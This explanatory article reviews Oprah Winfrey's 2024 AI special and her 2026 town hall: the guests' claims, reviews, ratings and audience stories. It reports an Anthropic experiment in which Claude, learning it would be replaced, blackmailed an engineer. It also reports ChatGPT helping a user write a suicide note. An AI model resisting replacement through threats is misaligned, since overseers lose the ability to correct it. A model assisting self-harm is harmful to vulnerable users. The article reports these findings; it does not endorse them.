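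Liability would weaken the race by making it expensive for every competitor to rush. It suits harms that leave a victim who can sue, such as those from fraud or a dangerous chatbot. It would be much less useful against the superintelligent AI mentioned in ABC's announcement, because a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Gates on medicine, school and work

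Gates called AI "the biggest technical advance in my lifetime". He imagined it as a third participant in medical appointments, which would transcribe the conversation and suggest a prescription while the doctor looked at the patient instead of a screen. He also imagined an AI tutor that was "always available" and adapted to what each pupil knew.

Global Village Space and Cape Argus criticised him for ignoring bias, pointing to research in which speech-recognition systems misheard Black speakers about twice as often as white speakers. The figure appears to come from Koenecke and colleagues' *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

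Those systems were four years old by the time of the special, and newer ones were more accurate. But the objection is still central to Gates's example, because an error in the transcript can lead the software to suggest the wrong prescription. A doctor who has stopped taking notes may also overlook transcription errors, such as a missing "not".

The objections to his tutor were weaker. Global Village Space noted that some schools had banned ChatGPT over plagiarism and misinformation. Plagiarism is a homework problem and has little to do with tutoring. Misinformation is more serious, because a pupil who is new to a subject will find it hard to spot the tutor's mistakes. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, had called on governments to set age limits and protect pupils' data.

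Gates was most cautious about jobs. According to SHRM, he expected profound changes in health care and education within ten years, followed by robots that could cook, clean, and do factory and warehouse work. Winfrey asked whether people would lose their dignity and sense of purpose along with their income.

Gates said it would be good if workers became 20 or 30 percent more productive, because the world has so many unmet needs. But with an increase of 300 percent, the same goods would take a quarter of the labour, so society could consume far more or work far less. Gates expected some of both, with shorter working weeks. "In the long run ... work won't be as important," he said, and he thought this was basically a good thing.

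He recognised that the gains would not spread by themselves, and that people would have to choose leaders who would take the "excess" and make sure everyone was "sharing fairly". SHRM quotes no mechanism for this, such as a tax or public ownership, so he left the hardest part of the problem to future politicians. The Center for AI Policy reported that he also wanted today's politicians to become familiar with the technology.

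He recommended that young people choose work that involves other people, such as mental health care and teaching, because "we can never have enough of that". But he could not rule out that software would eventually get good at such work too.

### Robinson on human self-regard

Robinson told Winfrey, "We're not enough in love with our own existence," as Book and Film Globe quotes her; #TheAlpha Newsletter's *Oprah's AI Special* omits "own". She thought people were entering another period of denying the beauty of their humanity and mechanising the things that make them human. She also said the people in control of AI's future seemed to have a dim view of what being human means.

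Wray described criminals who misuse AI, and the tests Altman discussed would look for unsafe systems. Robinson's objection would hold even if every system worked perfectly and nobody misused it. It applies most directly to the future Altman described with enthusiasm, in which a machine designs a person's house and then builds it. Safety tests could not detect the loss she had in mind, and she offered no policy to prevent it.

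At the end, Winfrey told viewers that the moment required "a different level of alertness" about what was real and about the difference between artificial intelligence and human wisdom. She said people would adapt, as they had before, but "the stakes for all of us could not be higher".

| Risk | Speaker | Remedy offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe AI systems | Altman | Government safety tests now, a regulatory framework later |
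| AI that rapidly improves itself | Altman | None in 2024; a safety case before training or release in 2026 |
| Economic change too fast to absorb | Altman | No complacency |
| Fake videos and voices | Brownlee, Wray | Vigilance |
| Sextortion and more capable criminals | Wray | Laws that keep up, with the details left to Congress |
| Foreign deception before the election | Wray | Awareness that online profiles may be false |
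| A race to release powerful AI | Harris and Raskin | Legal liability for AI companies, proposed the day after the broadcast |
| Loss of jobs and dignity | Gates | Leaders who share the gains fairly; work that involves other people |
| Contempt for what is human | Robinson | No policy; more love of human existence |

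## How reviewers and viewers judged the special

Two reviewers described the special as frightening. Omar Gallaga wrote in Book and Film Globe that Winfrey raised serious fears, asked tough questions, particularly of Altman, and ended with a warning. He thought some critics of the guest list had been wrong to expect her to gloss over AI's dangers, as he felt she had done with Ozempic in her weight-loss special. He also thought she had managed, "somewhat miraculously", to explain a shapeless subject to people who know little about technology. But he acknowledged that an hour of prime time gives AI a "major validating moment" whatever the guests say about it.

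One passage in Gallaga's review inadvertently supports the critics. He offered readers who suspected Altman of hype the opinion of Bill Gates, who ranked AI above the PC, the phone and the internet. But Gates's agreement with Altman was hardly independent, given Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. If a professional technology writer could present Gates as a second opinion, many viewers probably saw him that way too.

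A reviewer for Laughing Place, a site that mostly covers ABC's owner, Disney, called the special "the scariest movie I've seen all year". The reviewer was so horrified by Altman's five minutes that they joked about getting rid of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They found the prospect of new cures thrilling but complained that Altman and Gates gave "vague non-answers" about the dangers. The reviewer thought Robinson came across best, calling her hopes and fears a "perfect summation" of how carefully people should proceed.

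Gallaga's praise for the questions is compatible with Laughing Place's criticism of the answers. For example, Winfrey asked Altman the right question, and he replied by talking about building trust over time. She had about five minutes with each guest, which left little time to ask again.

Quartz, which published a news report rather than a review, reminded readers about the Superalignment team and added that critics, including former employees, had warned of "serious risks" from OpenAI and its ambitions.

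### Dash's predictions

Without seeing the programme, Anil Dash wrote a post predicting its failings, which he has not updated. The table compares his twelve predictions with what the press reported.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI" would mean recent commercial systems, with little about earlier ones | Undecidable | Brownlee showed OpenAI's Sora, but Book and Film Globe also mentions timelines and history montages |
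| Nobody would discuss public ownership of AI | Undecidable | Gates wanted leaders to share the gains, which does not require public ownership |
| State-led AI would come up only as a race with China | Undecidable | Book and Film Globe mentions a "global AI arms race" but not China |
| The risks would be lost creative jobs and contrived future scenarios | Refuted | Wray discussed sextortion and foreign deception |
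| Nobody would speak for labour | Undecidable | No union official on the guest list, but the programme included unnamed members of the public |
| Nobody would raise consent to the use of data | Undecidable | No mention in press accounts |
| Nobody would mention illegal data collection or changed terms of service | Undecidable | No mention in press accounts |
| Speakers would call errors "hallucinations" | Undecidable | No press account quotes a guest using the word |
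| Nobody would mention AI that helps decide whom to kill | Undecidable | No mention in press accounts |
| Nobody would appear whose relative such a system had targeted | Undecidable | The members of the public talked about using AI, which makes this likely |
| The programme would ignore how loosely people use the term "AI" | Undecidable | No press account describes a discussion of the term |
| Winfrey would close on a "feel-good" note | Refuted | She said the stakes "could not be higher" |

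Two of Dash's predictions failed, and press accounts are not enough to settle the other ten. Journalists report what guests say and seldom list what they leave out, so a subject missing from the coverage may still have been in the programme. Dash was probably right about most of the omissions, though. If Altman's interview had included a dispute over stolen training data, somebody would very likely have reported it. Watching the 45-minute streaming version would settle nearly all ten.

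The verdict on Winfrey's ending is debatable. Quartz quotes her reassuring viewers that "We are this planet's most adaptable creatures" and "We will adapt again," but she immediately went on to tell them to keep their eyes on what was real. Dash's description of the whole programme as a commercial for AI companies is also debatable, because it made a reviewer want to get rid of a voice assistant.

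### How many people watched

The special did badly among adults aged 18 to 49, the group that advertisers traditionally pay most to reach. The TV Ratings Guide's *ABC Renew/Cancel Week 2* (2024) gives it a rating of 0.18, meaning that 0.18 percent of Americans of that age, or roughly a quarter of a million people, were watching. Winfrey's weight-loss special in March had reached 0.43, so her audience in this group fell by nearly 60 percent. Every programme the site lists for CBS, NBC and Fox that evening rated higher, from the comedy "Mr. Throwback" at 0.20 to "Big Brother" at 0.57.

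The special faced strong competition from football. The Buffalo Bills' game against the Miami Dolphins averaged 14.96 million viewers on Amazon Prime Video that night, according to ABC News' *Bills-Dolphins Thursday night game was third most-watched in Amazon Prime Video history*. But even with Winfrey and the head of OpenAI, the special rated no higher than a repeat of the game show "Press Your Luck" that ABC had shown the Thursday before, also against a big football game. The TV Ratings Guide lists the repeat at 0.19.

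The rating leaves out viewers over 49, who make up a large part of the network television audience, and anyone who watched later on Hulu. There seems to be no reliable figure for the total audience or good record of what ordinary viewers thought. The audience figures ABC published that week for its late-night news programme "Nightline", which ABC News (2024) said had covered Winfrey and AI, do not include the special.

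Karla Ortiz feared that the special would be many people's first information about generative AI. Given its low rating, it probably introduced the subject to fewer people than she feared, at least among younger adults. The smaller audience also limited any good Wray's warnings could do.

### The 2026 town hall

Winfrey returned to the subject in spring 2026 with *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, a town hall on The Oprah Podcast. Her studio audience had just watched "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", a documentary due in cinemas on 27 March. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, joined by video and said he had started the film because AI scared him and his wife was expecting their first child. He explained that an "apocaloptimist" sees both the promise and the peril of AI.

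Tristan Harris also appears in the film and, according to the *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Roher was more guarded, telling Winfrey to be skeptical of anyone who predicts the end of the world in five years or promises a utopia.

| | Special, 2024 | Town hall, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | 45 minutes without advertising | About 70 minutes |
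| AI company leaders | Altman, in an interview | None in person; Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in film clips |
| Harris and Raskin | One of six interviews | On stage for most of the programme |
| Other invited speakers | Gates, Brownlee, Wray, Robinson | Roher and the futurist Sinéad Bovell |
| Members of the public | Short interviews about using AI | Six people with detailed stories of harm or benefit |
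| Main remedies | Safety tests, alertness, a fair share of the gains | Laws, international limits, boycotts, public pressure |

The Center for Humane Technology, Harris and Raskin's nonprofit, says that the special "offered an introduction" to their argument and that the town hall "goes much deeper". It describes AI's current path as leading to a "profoundly anti-human future". The Center is not a neutral judge of the town hall, since its founders did most of the talking, but they did have more time there to explain their argument.

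It also says that the two men first met Winfrey as guests on the special. Winfrey remembered first hearing them at a conference, which left her feeling that her "head was blown". Both accounts may be true if she was only in the audience there. If the conference came first, it would help explain why she booked them in 2024 and would mean that Altman was not her only early guide to AI.

#### Stories from the audience

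Wray had described sextortion as an investigator in 2024, while Elliston Berry, who was 16, spoke in 2026 as a victim of AI-made sexual images. When she was 14, a classmate took an innocent photo of her from Instagram, used an AI program to remove her clothes and spread the result on social media. He did the same to eight of her friends. The police told her family they could do nothing.

Berry and her mother, Anna, took the case to their congressman and then to a senator, and campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act. Berry explained that this federal law makes publishing such images a crime punishable by up to two or three years in prison, and requires technology companies to remove them. The act partly addressed Wray's complaint that the law lagged behind the technology.

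Laura Reiley spoke about her daughter Sophie, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who had confided in ChatGPT before she took her own life. A friend found the conversations six months later. Reiley said the chatbot at first advised Sophie to seek professional help, but not forcefully enough. It later responded with sympathy where a therapist would have questioned Sophie's reasoning, and it helped her write a suicide note.

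Reiley wanted chatbots to direct people in danger to a hotline or alert the authorities, but she worried about privacy and about a rule that could lead to involuntary commitment. She said that millions of people use chatbots in place of therapy they cannot get, and that many find them helpful.

After a divorce in 2023 left another guest without an income or health care, she set up Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with material on different kinds of therapy and instructions on how to respond. She used it to calm down before answering her boss. Winfrey asked whether it just told her what she wanted to hear, and the guest said it would challenge her if she asked it to.

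Harris and Raskin approved of her set-up but said most people use the default version, which companies have a commercial reason to make habit-forming. They used the term "chat bait" for the follow-up questions chatbots ask to prolong a conversation. Their organisation had advised on the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT, so they had a stake in the issue. No company representative was there to reply.

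Two other guests were grateful for AI. One of them, Susan, was a former smoker with a suspicious nodule in her lung that her surgeon would normally have watched for three to six months. Software that analysed her scan put the likelihood of cancer at eight out of ten, so he operated and found a malignant tumour. Winfrey introduced her as someone who said AI had saved her life. The software brought her operation forward by several months, but nobody can know whether waiting would have killed her.

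A video introduced Rachel, a South Carolina farmer who used ChatGPT to keep records, identify machine parts and learn what a slip clutch was before her colleagues noticed she didn't know. The video was more like an advertisement for ChatGPT than anything the press had reported from the 2024 special.

#### Jobs, bias and extinction

Gates had expected shorter working weeks. Bovell expected less stable work, with most people selling their skills project by project and retraining as AI became able to do more. She said nobody had worked out how to share the gains, a question Gates had also left open.

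Winfrey brought up Black people whom police had misidentified using facial recognition. Bovell replied that AI systems reproduce the prejudice in their data, and that companies could correct much of it but mostly chose not to. Harris and Raskin blamed the race between companies, which directs money and effort toward making AI more powerful. They said that spending on this was 2,000 times the spending on safety and control, but gave no source.

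They also had new evidence. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude read a fictional company's emails and learned that engineers planned to replace it and that the lead engineer was having an affair. It then wrote an email to blackmail him. Anthropic had given the model both facts, so the test does not show how often this would happen in a real office. It does show that a model can resort to blackmail without a person suggesting it.

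Winfrey asked how AI could "physically eliminate the human race", the most direct question in either programme. Harris and Raskin first described a cyberattack on electricity, water, hospitals and transport everywhere at once, but conceded that this would not kill everyone. For extinction itself, they relied on the analogy that chimpanzees could not have imagined nuclear weapons, so people should not expect to foresee what a much more intelligent AI might do.

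The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who feels safe because they cannot picture the danger. But it doesn't show that the danger is likely, and it doesn't answer Winfrey's question about how it would happen.

#### What people could do

Laughing Place had complained in 2024 that the frightened guests had no visible goal. Winfrey now raised the same point, asking, "So what do you want us to do?" Harris and Raskin wanted laws and international limits on AI that people might lose control of. They argued that the United States and China could agree on this because neither wants the other to build such a system. An agreement would depend on both governments believing that they could lose control, and on each being able to check that the other is complying. Harris and Raskin did not explain how this checking would work.

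They also distinguished between narrow AI, such as software that reads scans, and general systems that act on their own and may surpass human intelligence. They said society could speed up work on narrow AI without building anything uncontrollable. Susan's story fits this plan well, but Rachel's is harder to place, since ChatGPT is useful on a farm because it can help with almost anything.

Bovell suggested that individuals contact members of Congress and ask their employers what happens to workers' data. Harris recommended a boycott. He said some people, though not a large number, had left ChatGPT for Claude after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the possible use of AI for mass surveillance and OpenAI took Anthropic's place. He argued that whole businesses and churches should switch too, because companies with large debts need growing numbers of users.

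This kind of boycott can reward a company for refusing a particular use of its technology. It does much less to slow the race that Harris and Raskin fear, since customers who leave OpenAI take their money to a competitor.
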